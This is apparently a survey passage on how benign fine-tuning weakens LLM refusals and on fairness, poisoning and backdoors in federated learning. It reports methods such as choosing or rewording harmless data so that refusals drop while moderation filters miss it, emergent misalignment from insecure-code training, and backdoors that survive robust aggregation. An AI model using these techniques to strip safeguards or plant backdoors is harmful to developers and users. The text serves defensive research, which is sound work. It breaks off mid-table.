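In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) found that the choice of harmless examples greatly affected how often the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on 100 harmless examples at a time, then sent it 520 harmful requests and used GPT-3.5 as the judge. The original model gave no fully harmful answers. After training on random Alpaca examples, it gave fully harmful answers to 13.0% of the requests, compared with 71.0% after training on selected ones. With Dolly, the figures were 8.2% and 53.3%.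 The Alpaca examples selected for Llama-2 also did more damage to Llama-3 8B than random ones did (57.0% against 25.9%).

The selected examples resembled harmful ones in their gradients or in the activations they produced. Resemblance in gradients matters because a training step of size η on example z lowers the loss on another example z′ by about

η · g(z) · g(z′)

where g is the gradient for each example. If a harmless answer and a harmful one have gradients that point in similar directions, learning the first also makes the second more likely.

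However, resemblance to harmful data does not explain the damage well on its own. The gradients of the harmless answers written as lists had a cosine similarity of only 0.05 with harmful gradients, compared with −0.04 for random examples. In one test, the Alpaca examples whose gradients were least like the harmful ones did at least as much damage as the most similar ones (53.1% against 46.6%). In a set of school mathematics problems, the examples whose activations looked most harmful did less damage than those whose activations looked least harmful (18.3% against 47.3%).

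The results for mathematics problems should concern ordinary developers, because fine-tuning on even 100 random problems led the model to answer 41.0% of the harmful requests. Selecting less damaging problems lowered this to 19.4%. He et al. describe the two sets as similarly useful for mathematics, but the selected problems raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the random ones.

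### The first few words

Several works, including *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which He and colleagues cite, suggest that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response. Once a response begins with an apology, a refusal is by far the most likely continuation.

Suppose a model opens 98% of its responses to harmful requests with an apology. It refuses 99% of the time after an apology and 5% of the time after any other opening. Its refusal rate is 0.98 · 0.99 + 0.02 · 0.05, or 97.1%. If fine-tuning lowers the share of apologies to 40% and changes nothing else, the refusal rate falls to 0.40 · 0.99 + 0.60 · 0.05, or 42.6%. Changing only how responses begin can therefore remove more than half of the refusals.

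He and colleagues have some evidence for this. They rewrote the answers in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, which changed how the answers began but not what they were about. This raised the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning from 13.0% to 55.5%. Lists also differ from ordinary text after the first word, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the opening. Guo and colleagues' test of a refusal-style prefix also supports this explanation.

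### Learning not to refuse

Safety-trained models also refuse some harmless requests that sound dangerous. In *Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues argue that such requests can do the most damage. If the training data pairs them with ordinary helpful answers, each example trains the model to answer where it would have refused. The model may then refuse less in general, including when a request is harmful.

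Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless instructions to which they had added alarming words, keeping the original answers. With four such words together at the end of each instruction, the model initially refused 94% of the instructions, but after fine-tuning it answered only 5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. With the same words scattered through each instruction, it initially refused 91% and later answered 69% of the harmful requests. With one scattered word, it initially refused 33% and later answered 11%. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning weakens refusals of harmful requests when the model initially refuses many of the training examples and cannot learn an easy rule for answering them, such as ignoring the last four words.

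In their main experiments they reworded whole instructions so that the model was more likely to refuse them. The table gives average harmfulness on AdvBench after fine-tuning, on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5:

| Model | Ordinary Alpaca data | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.04 | 2.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.13 | 2.82 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.00 | 2.08 |

A moderation model flagged none of the reworded examples, so a filter for harmful content would not catch them. Harmfulness after training rose with the share of instructions that the original model refused. Across four versions of the same 100 examples, refusal rates of 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% led to harmfulness of 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively.

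Serious harm increases less than a count of refusals suggests. In one test, 94% of the responses contained no refusal phrase, but their average harmfulness was only 2.47. The explanation doesn't easily account for the earlier findings. Llama 3.1 8B initially refused only 2% of the Alpaca examples from the 2024 study, yet fine-tuning on similar examples removed most of Llama-2's refusals. Llama-2 may have refused more of the examples before fine-tuning.

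Ordinary Alpaca data barely affected these newer models, in contrast to the 2023 results. The reason could be better safety training or the smaller fine-tuning set of 1,000 examples. Other harmless data can still make a model less safe. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, five passes through a set of database-programming examples raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 1.5% to 28.5%.

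### What variation between runs does to these claims

Many of these figures come from a single training run, although safety scores can vary considerably between runs. Fraser and colleagues tested 150 fine-tuned versions of their models. Repeated tests of one model at temperature 0.7 also gave different results, and the fine-tuned models varied more than the originals. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones.

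The claim that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals still holds, because harmfulness rose for both open models on both datasets. The difference between selected and random Alpaca examples is also too large to be chance. Random examples averaged 13.0% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points, so a single run could easily have given 5% or 21% but was very unlikely to give the 71% seen with selected examples.

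Smaller differences are much less certain. Llama-2's results after Alpaca and Dolly, 16.1% and 12.1%, are too close to show that one dataset is worse. Qi and colleagues found that more passes through the data did not necessarily do more damage, while Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness either rose or stayed high. The experiments with alarming words used one run per setting, so only their large differences are informative.

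Fine-tuning through a company's service may no longer carry the risk measured in 2023. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the same kinds of data, the resulting model was less harmful than the original. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards, because the training log mentioned a safety evaluation. OpenAI doesn't disclose enough to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of any safeguards.

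### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects far from those in the fine-tuning data. Fraser and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code. The model then behaved badly on many unrelated requests, an effect Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment.

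Insecure code is not harmless data, so the experiment does not show that an ordinary programming dataset would have this effect. But the training examples covered one narrow subject, and a developer who tested only the model's code would have missed most of the change. The account by Wang and colleagues involves the same kind of generalisation, in which a model applies a change learned on one set of inputs to others. Safety tests after fine-tuning therefore need to include subjects absent from the training data.

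### Whether LoRA is safer

Guo and colleagues report that LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, reduces the early loss of refusals, but that this protection weakens as the amount of training data grows.

LoRA limits how many directions a weight matrix can change in, but not which directions or how far. This may not be enough to protect refusals, which seem to depend on few directions. Zhang and colleagues found that ten directions contained about 85% of the squared size of the refusal gradient in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 45% for mathematics. A LoRA update of rank 8 or 16 could therefore undo much of the refusal behaviour.

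Results with LoRA vary as widely as those with full fine-tuning. Harmfulness rose in every open model that Fraser and colleagues trained with LoRA. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to train a Llama-2 model to judge whether film reviews were positive. The model's harmfulness hardly changed, but they had chosen a low learning rate to avoid a large increase. LoRA with a low learning rate and little data is probably safer than aggressive full fine-tuning, but developers still have to test the resulting model.

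### Mixing in refusals

The easiest defence is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Adding 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples lowered the rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively. The rate before fine-tuning was 5.5%, so even the best result reversed less than half of the increase. Using more than 250 examples did not clearly help.

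The protection also weakens with longer training. In the database-programming tests, without a defence, Llama 3.1 8B answered 45.0% of harmful requests after 20 passes over the training data. Mixing in safety examples reduced this to 38.5%, and DeepAlign, a method that focuses on the first tokens of a response, reduced it to 25.0%.

### Sparing the directions that refusals depend on

Safety-preserving fine-tuning, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, changes the training steps themselves. At each step it computes the task gradient g_u from the developer's data and a safety gradient g_s from one harmful question with a refusal. If their product g_s · g_u is positive or zero, the step goes ahead unchanged. If it is negative, the step would make the refusal less likely, so the method removes part of the task gradient:

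G = G_u − U · Uᵀ · G_u

Here G_u is the task gradient for one weight matrix, and U contains the main directions of the safety gradient, usually about ten.

For example, let the safety gradient be (1, 0) and the task gradient (−0.6, 0.8). The method removes the task gradient's first component and leaves (0, 0.8), which cuts the expected progress on the task from 1 to 0.64, a loss of 36%. The loss is much smaller when the gradients conflict less. If the task gradient is (−0.1, 0.995), the step loses only 1% of its progress.

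The results on harmless data look very good. The table gives the share of harmful requests answered, followed by the task score after ordinary and safety-preserving fine-tuning:

| Model and task | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safety-preserving | Task score, ordinary / safety-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 84.9 / 84.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 1.5% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 98.3 / 98.0 |
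| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 23.6% | 29.4% | 1.8% | 51.5 / 51.5 |
| Mistral 7B, programming | 23.6% | 34.5% | 4.2% | 85.6 / 85.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | 12.1% | 14.5% | 0.3% | 80.9 / 80.9 |

Mistral answered 23.6% of harmful requests before training on mathematics and 1.8% afterwards. Zhang and colleagues attribute such gains to training steps that happened to align with the safety gradient. The model may also have become more cautious in general. Scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge do not measure whether it now refuses harmless requests, as the student models in *RealSafe-R1* did.

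The researchers also prove a limit on how much the safety loss can grow at each step, but the proof assumes that the method removes all conflict with the safety gradient. In Llama, ten directions contain only about 85% of that gradient's squared norm, so some conflict can remain.

### Restoring refusals afterwards

A developer can instead fine-tune the model normally and repair its safety afterward, which some methods do during quantization. Huang and colleagues explain that companies offering fine-tuning rarely repeat the full safety training because it is expensive and may undo the customer's fine-tuning. Repairs such as resetting or pruning the most damaging changes are cheaper.

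Zhang and colleagues compared eleven ways of training Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics mixed with harmful examples, a harder test than harmless data alone. Here are seven of them:

| Defence | Harmful requests answered | Mathematics | General knowledge (MMLU) | Extra GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 84.9% | 69.2% | – |
| Safety examples mixed in (SafeTune) | 29.4% | 82.7% | 65.1% | 0.40 |
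| Particular attention to first tokens (DeepAlign) | 1.5% | 83.6% | 68.8% | 0.72 |
| Safety-preserving fine-tuning | 0.0% | 84.7% | 69.0% | 0.35 |
| Repair afterwards (Antidote) | 15.3% | 81.0% | 64.5% | 0.04 |
| Repair afterwards (DirectionAlign) | 7.5% | 83.4% | 67.2% | 1.33 |
| Repair afterwards (EnchTable) | 5.4% | 84.0% | 68.5% | 0.91 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the original model's mathematics score of 76.7% by 8.2 points. Antidote reduces that gain by nearly half but adds almost no computing time. EnchTable reduces it by about a tenth and adds almost an hour. Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data reduces the gain by about a quarter and leaves far more harmful answers than any of the repairs.

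The inventors tested their own method against its competitors, so an independent comparison could change the order. The 1.5-point gap between DeepAlign and safety-preserving fine-tuning is also small compared with the variation between training runs. But the repairs show that a developer can recover most refusals while keeping most of what the model learned, which fits the finding that fine-tuning leaves much of the refusal signal in place.

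## Federated learning: accuracy and fairness across unequal clients

In federated learning, the server never sees the clients' data, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a model can read the training data. The data can also differ greatly between clients. One hospital may treat mostly children and another mostly pensioners, yet both receive the same shared model.

Suppose the model has a single weight w. A large client has 900 training examples and a loss of (w − 2)², which is lowest at w = 2. A small client has 100 examples and a loss of (w − 10)². Federated averaging weights clients by their number of examples, so it tries to minimise

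0.9 · (w − 2)² + 0.1 · (w − 10)²

The minimum is at w = 2.8, where the large client's loss is 0.64 and the small client's is 51.84. If each client had 500 examples, the minimum would be at w = 6, where both would have a loss of 16 and the model would suit neither.

### Client drift

Averaging clients' models can also miss the best compromise between them. Communication is slow, so clients usually take many training steps before sending an update, and each step moves a client's copy further towards the optimum for its own data. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues call this client drift in *SCAFFOLD* (2019) and prove that it can slow federated averaging even when every client takes part in every round.

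For example, suppose two clients have the same amount of data, one with a loss of (w − 2)² and the other with a loss of 3(w − 10)². Their average loss is lowest at w = 8, closer to the optimum of the client whose loss rises more steeply. But if both clients train until they reach their own optimum, they return 2 and 10, which the server averages to 6 in every round. The average loss is 32 at w = 6, compared with 24 at w = 8. If the clients instead sent an update after every small step, the model would converge to 8, but this would take many more rounds.

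SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of the local steps. Client i keeps an estimate c_i of its own gradient, and the server keeps the average c over all clients. A step of size η on the client's copy y_i is then

y_i ← y_i − η · (g_i(y_i) − c_i + c)

where g_i is the client's current gradient. In the example, the gradients at w = 8 are 12 and −12, with an average of 0. The correction cancels each client's own pull, so both copies stay at 8.

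Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, which they divided among 100 clients. In the hardest version they sorted the images by label, so that each client had only a few kinds of character. In a milder version, 10% of each client's images were a random sample. The table gives the number of rounds a simple classifier needed to reach 50% accuracy:

| Local passes per round | Averaging, sorted | SCAFFOLD, sorted | Averaging, 10% random | SCAFFOLD, 10% random |
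|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 77 | 74 | 62 |
| 5 | 428 | 152 | 34 | 20 |
| 10 | 711 | 286 | 25 | 16 |
| 20 | over 1,000 | 266 | 18 | 11 |

More local training slowed averaging on the sorted data but sped it up when the clients' data overlapped a little. Drift may therefore be a smaller problem for many real clients than the results on sorted data suggest. SCAFFOLD's advantage in final accuracy was also modest. With a small neural network and sorted data, it reached 80.1% after 1,000 rounds, while averaging reached 78.7%.

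FedProx, another correction method, penalises the distance between a client's model and the server's. It was slower than plain averaging throughout these tests, but Karimireddy and colleagues kept the penalty strength fixed, and tuning it might have helped.

SCAFFOLD needs clients that take part repeatedly, because a phone that takes part only once never builds a useful estimate of its own gradient. More importantly, correcting drift only helps training reach the minimum of the weighted average loss. In the first example, that minimum is still at 2.8, so helping the small client requires a different objective.

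### Two kinds of fairness

*FairFedMed* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, distinguishes site fairness, which means consistent accuracy across institutions, from group fairness, which means comparable results for demographic groups. Either can hold without the other. Suppose two hospitals each treat 100 men and 100 women, and two models have these accuracies:

| | Hospital A, men | Hospital A, women | Hospital B, men | Hospital B, women |
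|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95% | 75% | 95% | 75% |
| Model 2 | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% |

Model 1 is 85% accurate at both hospitals but 20 points less accurate for women than for men. Model 2 is 80% accurate overall for both men and women but 20 points less accurate at hospital B than at hospital A.

A model can also be equally accurate for two groups within every client but less accurate for one of them overall. If 80% of the men went to hospital A and 80% of the women to hospital B, Model 2 would be 86% accurate for men and 74% for women, although neither hospital would find a gap among its own patients. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that enforcing fairness either within clients or across them affects the other, and that achieving both reduces accuracy more as the clients' data become more different.

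### Agnostic federated learning

The mix of data in training may not match the people who use the model. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, imagine a server that learns mainly from expensive phones, 70% of whose owners are technical users, while most people own cheaper phones, where the share is 5%. Their remedy is to prepare for the worst possible mixture of clients:

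minimise over w: max over λ of Σ λ_k · L_k(w)

Here L_k is client k's loss, and the weights λ_k are at least zero and add up to 1. If every mixture is allowed, the worst one puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss, so the method minimises the highest client loss. In the first example it gives w = 6, which cuts the small client's loss from 51.84 to 16 but raises the average loss per example from 5.76 to 16.

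Mohri and colleagues tested the agnostic method on a few large groups of data, not on phones. In one test, the model predicted from census records whether a person had a high income. The training data contained 413 people with doctorates and 32,148 without. The agnostic method raised accuracy for people with doctorates from 69.6% to 71.5% and lowered it for everyone else from 82.2% to 80.2%. In a population of the same size and mix as the training data, that would mean about 8 more correct predictions for people with doctorates and about 650 fewer for everyone else.

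Improving the worst results can worsen others, depending on the data. On photographs of three kinds of clothing, accuracy on shirts, the hardest kind, rose from 71.2% to 74.5%, and average accuracy rose slightly. In a language model trained on film dialogue and formal documents, perplexity improved from 97 to 86 on the documents but worsened from 62.5 to 78.5 on the dialogue.

Among thousands of phones, the worst-served client may have very few examples or bad labels, and the method would then fit the whole model to that noise. Mohri and colleagues therefore suggest grouping clients, for example by native language. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) takes this approach for large networks of devices, where a client typically has only a few hundred examples.

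### q-fair federated learning

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, propose an adjustable compromise between the average and the worst client. Their objective is

minimise over w: Σ p_k / (q + 1) · F_k(w)^(q+1)

where F_k is client k's loss and p_k its usual weight, such as its share of the examples. The gradient of this sum is Σ p_k · F_k^q · ∇F_k, so each client's pull on the model is multiplied by its loss to the power q. If one client's loss is twice another's, it gets twice the extra weight at q = 1 and four times at q = 2. Setting q to 0 gives the ordinary average, and a very large q gives the agnostic method. In the example with one weight:

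| Objective | w | Large client's loss | Small client's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (q = 0) | 2.8 | 0.64 | 51.8 |
| q = 1 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 29.2 |
| Worst client only | 6 | 16 | 16 |

Li and colleagues simulated networks of devices with four datasets. Each cell gives the result for ordinary averaging, then for the q-fair method:

| Data | Average accuracy | Worst 10% of devices | Best 10% of devices | Variance across devices |
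|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (q = 1) | 80.8% / 79.0% | 18.8% / 31.1% | 100% / 100% | 724 / 472 |
| Vehicle sensors (q = 5) | 87.3% / 87.7% | 43.0% / 69.9% | 95.7% / 94.0% | 291 / 48 |
| Tweets (q = 1) | 65.1% / 66.5% | 15.9% / 23.0% | 100% / 100% | 697 / 509 |
| Shakespeare (q = 0.001) | 51.1% / 52.1% | 39.7% / 42.1% | 72.9% / 69.0% | 82 / 54 |

The method can help considerably, as it did on the vehicle data, where the worst-served devices gained 27 points and the average did not fall. That dataset also accounts for much of the 45% average reduction in variance that Li and colleagues report, because the reductions on the others are between 27% and 35%. The Shakespeare result is weak evidence because, with q at 0.001, a device with twice the loss of another gets only 0.07% more weight. The lower variance there probably comes from chance or from the method's different step sizes.

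Li and colleagues also compared their q-fair method with the agnostic one on the census and clothing data. Accuracy for people with doctorates was 69.9% with ordinary averaging, 73.0% with the agnostic method and 74.4% with the q-fair method. For shirts, it was 66.0%, 71.4% and 74.7%. The agnostic results varied by 2 to 4 points between runs, so the q-fair method's lead is uncertain, but it does about as well or better for the worst-served group.

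Both methods can put too much weight on clients whose data are hard for any model. Suppose one client could reach a loss of 0.50 by training alone and gets 0.55 from the shared model, while another could reach 0.10 but gets 0.35. The q-fair method gives the first client more weight, although the second has five times as much to gain. Erraji and Perrot (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, instead try to equalise the gap between the shared model's loss and that of each client's best local model. Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt (2025), in *FAIRVAR*, keep the goal of similar performance across clients and add a penalty based on how much the gradients vary. They report more even accuracy across clients, with little or no drop in average accuracy.

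### How biased clients affect the others

These methods cover demographic groups only if the clients happen to match them. In *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, Chang and Shokri (2023) tested whether joining a federation makes a client's model less fair to such groups. Their 51 clients were the 50 US states and Puerto Rico, each with 1,000 census records for training and 2,000 for testing. They also divided celebrity portraits at random among clients that trained a model to predict age.

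For each task they compared models that clients trained alone, a model trained on all the data in one place, and a federated model. The table gives the average equalized odds difference on the clients' own data, the measure of group fairness used in the trust benchmark for compressed language models, where 0 means no gap and 1 is the largest possible:

| Task and groups compared | Trained alone | Pooled data | Federated |
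|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Public health insurance, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Employment, by sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Age in portraits, by sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

Federated learning raised accuracy on every task, including from 73.8% to 78.5% on income, but it widened the gap between men and women on the income task by about a third. Chang and Shokri conclude that the federated algorithm itself adds bias, but their results support this only for some tasks. On health insurance and employment, the federated models were about as fair as the pooled ones and fairer than those trained alone. On the income task, pooling the data accounts for 0.031 of the 0.052 increase in the gap between the sexes, and the remaining 0.021 is smaller than the pooled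 model's variation between runs. The portraits are better evidence because the federated model differs more from the pooled one on that task.

Clients whose models had small gaps when trained alone tended to get a less fair model from the federation, while those with large gaps tended to get a fairer one. This is partly to be expected, because any shared model replaces very different local models with a single one. To measure the influence of individual clients, Chang and Shokri recalculated each round's average without one client's update and measured how the other clients' gaps changed. Throughout training, updates from clients with large gaps tended to make the shared model less fair for the other clients. Chang and Shokri did not retrain without the clients with large gaps, so it is unclear how much fairer the final model would have been.

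The income model's bias depended heavily on 104 of its 1,792 parameters, the ones that multiply the field recording a person's sex. Biased clients increased these weights during local training, and averaging passed the increase on. Multiplying the 104 weights by 0.1 in the finished model cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy only from 78.5% to 77.9%. Multiplying them by 10 raised the gap to 0.96. A server could make this repair without seeing any data, but only if sex is an input. If the model has to infer sex from occupation or working hours, the bias will probably be spread over many more weights.

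### Slow, weak and offline devices

Phones often train only while they are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, and servers may stop waiting for slow ones. *DisAgg* (2026) reports that excluding the slowest 10% of clients sped up training markedly and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 1.5%. This average can hide a larger loss among the excluded clients. If the whole loss fell on them, their accuracy would drop by about 15 points. Filters that reject unusual clients as possible attackers can exclude people in the same way.

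Slow phones produce different data from fast ones. Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction*, studied the movements of more than 53,000 phones in a European capital. Owners of high-end phones travelled further and less predictably than owners of low-end ones. Low-end phones made up 22% of the phones there but 41% of those in a national catalogue from 2022, so training data from the capital would include too few of them. Choosing clients so that every class of phone was fairly represented improved fairness by up to 34.5% without lowering accuracy. FedProx improved fairness by 21.5% and doesn't require the server to know which phone each client has.

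Absences are harder to correct when similar devices drop out together. *Robust Synchronisation for Federated Learning in The Face of Correlated Device Failure* (2026) examines how this slows training and creates unfairness between groups. *FLOSS* (2025) treats slow devices and users who opt out as a problem of missing data. A standard statistical remedy is to give five times the weight to a client that takes part one time in five, but this can't help a group that never takes part.

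A server can instead give weak devices a smaller part of the model to train. HeteroFL, an early method of this kind described in *Capacity Confounds and Coverage Guarantees in Adaptive Sub-model Federated Learning* (2026), gives them a narrower version of the network, so only clients with powerful devices train the remaining parameters. How the server averages the clients' updates also matters. Suppose three of ten equally weighted clients hold a parameter and each raises it by 0.3. If the server counts the other seven clients' updates as zero, the parameter rises by only 0.09. *Breaking the Capacity Bottleneck in Model-Heterogeneous Federated Learning via Gradual Model Restoration* (2025) therefore averages each parameter only over the clients that hold it, which restores the rise of 0.3 but still leaves out the other seven clients' data.

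Smaller models don't always help devices with slow connections. Secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, requires every client to send a full-length update, with zeros for any parts missing from a smaller model. In *CLIP* (2025), one client on a 4G connection among clients on 5G lengthened training by 12.7%, and giving it a smaller model would not have shortened the transfer.

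### Compressed updates and privacy noise

Clients can save bandwidth by sending only their largest weight changes or by rounding the changes to a few bits. *Gradient Compression May Hurt Generalization* (2026) finds that this can make a model's loss more sensitive to small changes in its weights, and that the model may do worse on new data. Accuracy on rare cases could suffer most. If a hospital's common cases change one weight by 0.5 and its rare cases change another by 0.02, sending only the larger change omits the update from the rare cases. Some methods save the unsent part and add it to the client's next update, which works only if the client takes part in training again.

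Privacy protection can also reduce accuracy for small groups. A client's update can reveal information about its data, so many systems use differential privacy, which limits the size of each contribution and adds random noise. The result then depends very little on any one person. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) explains why the same noise harms small groups more. The signal a model can learn from a group grows roughly with the square root of the group's size, while the noise stays constant. A group of 10,000 people has a signal about ten times as strong as a group of 100. In experiments, accuracy changed little for majority groups but collapsed for underrepresented ones. The same problem arises in non-federated training that adds such noise.

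The limit on update size can add to the damage. If the limit is 1, an update of size 0.8 passes unchanged, but one of size 5 is scaled down to 1, losing four fifths of its size. The work on pruning showed that groups the model serves badly tend to have larger gradients, so the limit may shrink their updates most.

Privacy also makes unfairness harder to correct. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (Xue and Yu, 2026) shows that privacy reduces a classifier's accuracy, and reduces it further when the classifier must also limit demographic disparity. This may be because the same noise distorts approval rates more in small groups. If noise shifts the number of approved applicants by 5, the measured approval rate is off by 0.1 percentage points in a group of 5,000 but by 10 points in a group of 50, which is more than many of the gaps a bank would want to close.

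## Federated learning: faulty or hostile clients, and the loss of refusals

A federated server builds its model from updates sent by devices it doesn't control. A client may have mislabelled records or may be run by someone who wants to damage the model, but the server receives only weight changes and cannot inspect the data behind them.

Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose two updates are 3 and 5 and the random number is 40. The server receives 43 and −35, which add up to 8 but reveal neither update. This protects privacy but prevents the server from noticing an unusual update.

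A bad update can make the shared model less accurate for everyone. It can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs with a particular feature. In 2018 Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that a hostile client could do this with little effect on the model's ordinary accuracy, so a server that checks only ordinary accuracy would miss the backdoor.

### Aggregation that tolerates outliers

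Suppose five clients propose changes of 1, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 20 to the same weight. The mean is 4.84, far from what four of the five proposed. Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits the effect of extreme values:

- The coordinate-wise median sorts the proposals for each weight separately and takes the middle one, here 1.1.
- The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of values from each end and averages the rest. Without 0.9 and 20, the result is (1 + 1.1 + 1.2) / 3, which is also 1.1.
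- Krum chooses one client's entire update, the one closest to its neighbours. With n clients, of which at most f are bad, it adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. Here n is 5 and f is 1, so two neighbours count. The scores are 0.02 for 1 and 1.1, 0.05 for 0.9 and 1.2, and about 711 for 20, so Krum picks 1 or 1.1.

These rules need an honest majority. If five clients propose 1, 1.1, 20, 21 and 22, and the last three are hostile, the median is 20. Krum's guarantee is stricter and requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so tolerating one bad client takes at least five updates. These conditions must hold in each round, not just across the whole federation. If three of ten clients are hostile and the server picks three at random, hostile clients form a majority in 22 of the 120 possible selections, or about 18% of rounds.

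The guarantees also assume that honest updates lie close together. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the assumptions that fail when clients fine-tune language models. It can fail in any federation whose clients have different data. Suppose three honest clients propose the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) because each has data about a different subject. Averaging the updates adds 1/3 to every weight, but taking the median for each weight gives 0, so the model learns nothing.

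### The cost to honest minorities and to privacy

A client with rare data can look like an attacker. Suppose six hospitals propose changes near 1, while two that treat a rare disease propose 4. A trimmed mean that drops two values from each end discards both of their values, and it may do so in every round. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) report a similar error in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*. When ten clients with different kinds of text fine-tuned a language model, Krum gave no weight to two of the honest clients.

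Fairness methods can conflict with defences that give unusual clients less weight. The q-fair method described earlier gives more influence to clients with a high loss, so a hostile client could gain influence by reporting a falsely high loss. A server that uses both kinds of method has to determine whether an unusual client needs more weight or less, without seeing its data.

Robust aggregation also conflicts with secure aggregation, because the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all need the individual updates that secure aggregation hides. One compromise is to sum the updates secretly within small groups and take the median of the group totals. But a hostile client can spoil its whole group, so if 100 clients form ten groups, five hostile clients can spoil half of them. Cryptographic protocols can apply some robust rules to hidden updates, but they need more computation and communication.

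### How serious poisoning is in practice

Experiments often assume that 20% to 50% of clients are hostile. In a keyboard app with ten million users, 20% would be two million phones. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that research has exaggerated the danger to large production systems, and that simple defences are enough to protect these systems against attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. Averaging already dilutes the effect of rare attackers. If one client in 1,000 proposes an update of 20 and the others propose 1, the mean is 1.019. Limiting update size stops the attacker from proposing 20,000 instead.

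This argument doesn't apply to a federation of ten hospitals, where one compromised client is 10% of the total. It is also weaker for backdoors, which need not lower overall accuracy. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun and colleagues argued that limiting the size of updates and adding a little noise could stop backdoors too. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) replied that backdoors on rare inputs can survive such defences. Few honest clients have examples of those inputs, so honest clients' updates do little to correct the model's behaviour on them.

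A federation with no hostile clients can still end up with a backdoor, because honest clients often train on public or crowd-sourced text that somebody else may have altered. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) reports that altering less than 10% of the training data, spread across honest clients, planted a backdoor that worked more than 85% of the time and left performance on the main task largely intact. Defences designed to find hostile clients failed, plausibly because every update contained a little of the backdoor and none stood out. Shejwalkar and colleagues may well be right about hostile phones, but the share of hostile clients may be the wrong thing to measure.

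### Adversarial training on unequal devices

Robust aggregation protects the training process, but it doesn't make the finished model resistant to adversarial examples. Federated adversarial training is meant to add that resistance. Each client trains on adversarial versions of its own images and sends its update as usual. Using ten PGD steps multiplies the computation by about eleven, so a phone that would otherwise train for 4 minutes per round would need about 44, which many owners would not accept.

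If the server has only strong devices run the attack and lets weak ones train normally, the weak devices' updates could undo much of the robustness that the strong devices add. Ordinary training can destroy robustness, as it did in Thorsteinsson and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

*Federated Robustness Propagation* (2021) proposes sharing robustness through batch normalization, which takes less computation. Batch-normalization layers rescale a network's activations according to their mean and spread, which differ between clean and attacked images. Clients with enough computing power for adversarial training measure these statistics on attacked images, and the other clients use the results instead of running attacks themselves. The paper reports substantial robustness even when only a small share of clients can run adversarial training. The shared statistics probably work less well when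 the two groups' images look very different.

### How a minority of clients can erode refusals

In language models, bad updates can also affect refusals. Ye and colleagues set up ten clients with 500 examples each. Seven had ordinary chatbot conversations, from one of two public collections called LMSYS-Chat and WildChat. The other three had harmful requests paired with harmful answers. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three clients to train small LoRA additions to Llama-2 7B. Afterwards, it could also repair the shared model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples of safe and helpful answers. The table gives the share of responses to AdvBench's harmful requests that an automatic judge rated safe, and a helpfulness score from 1 to 10:

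| Method | Safe, LMSYS-Chat | Safe, WildChat | Helpfulness, LMSYS-Chat | Helpfulness, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
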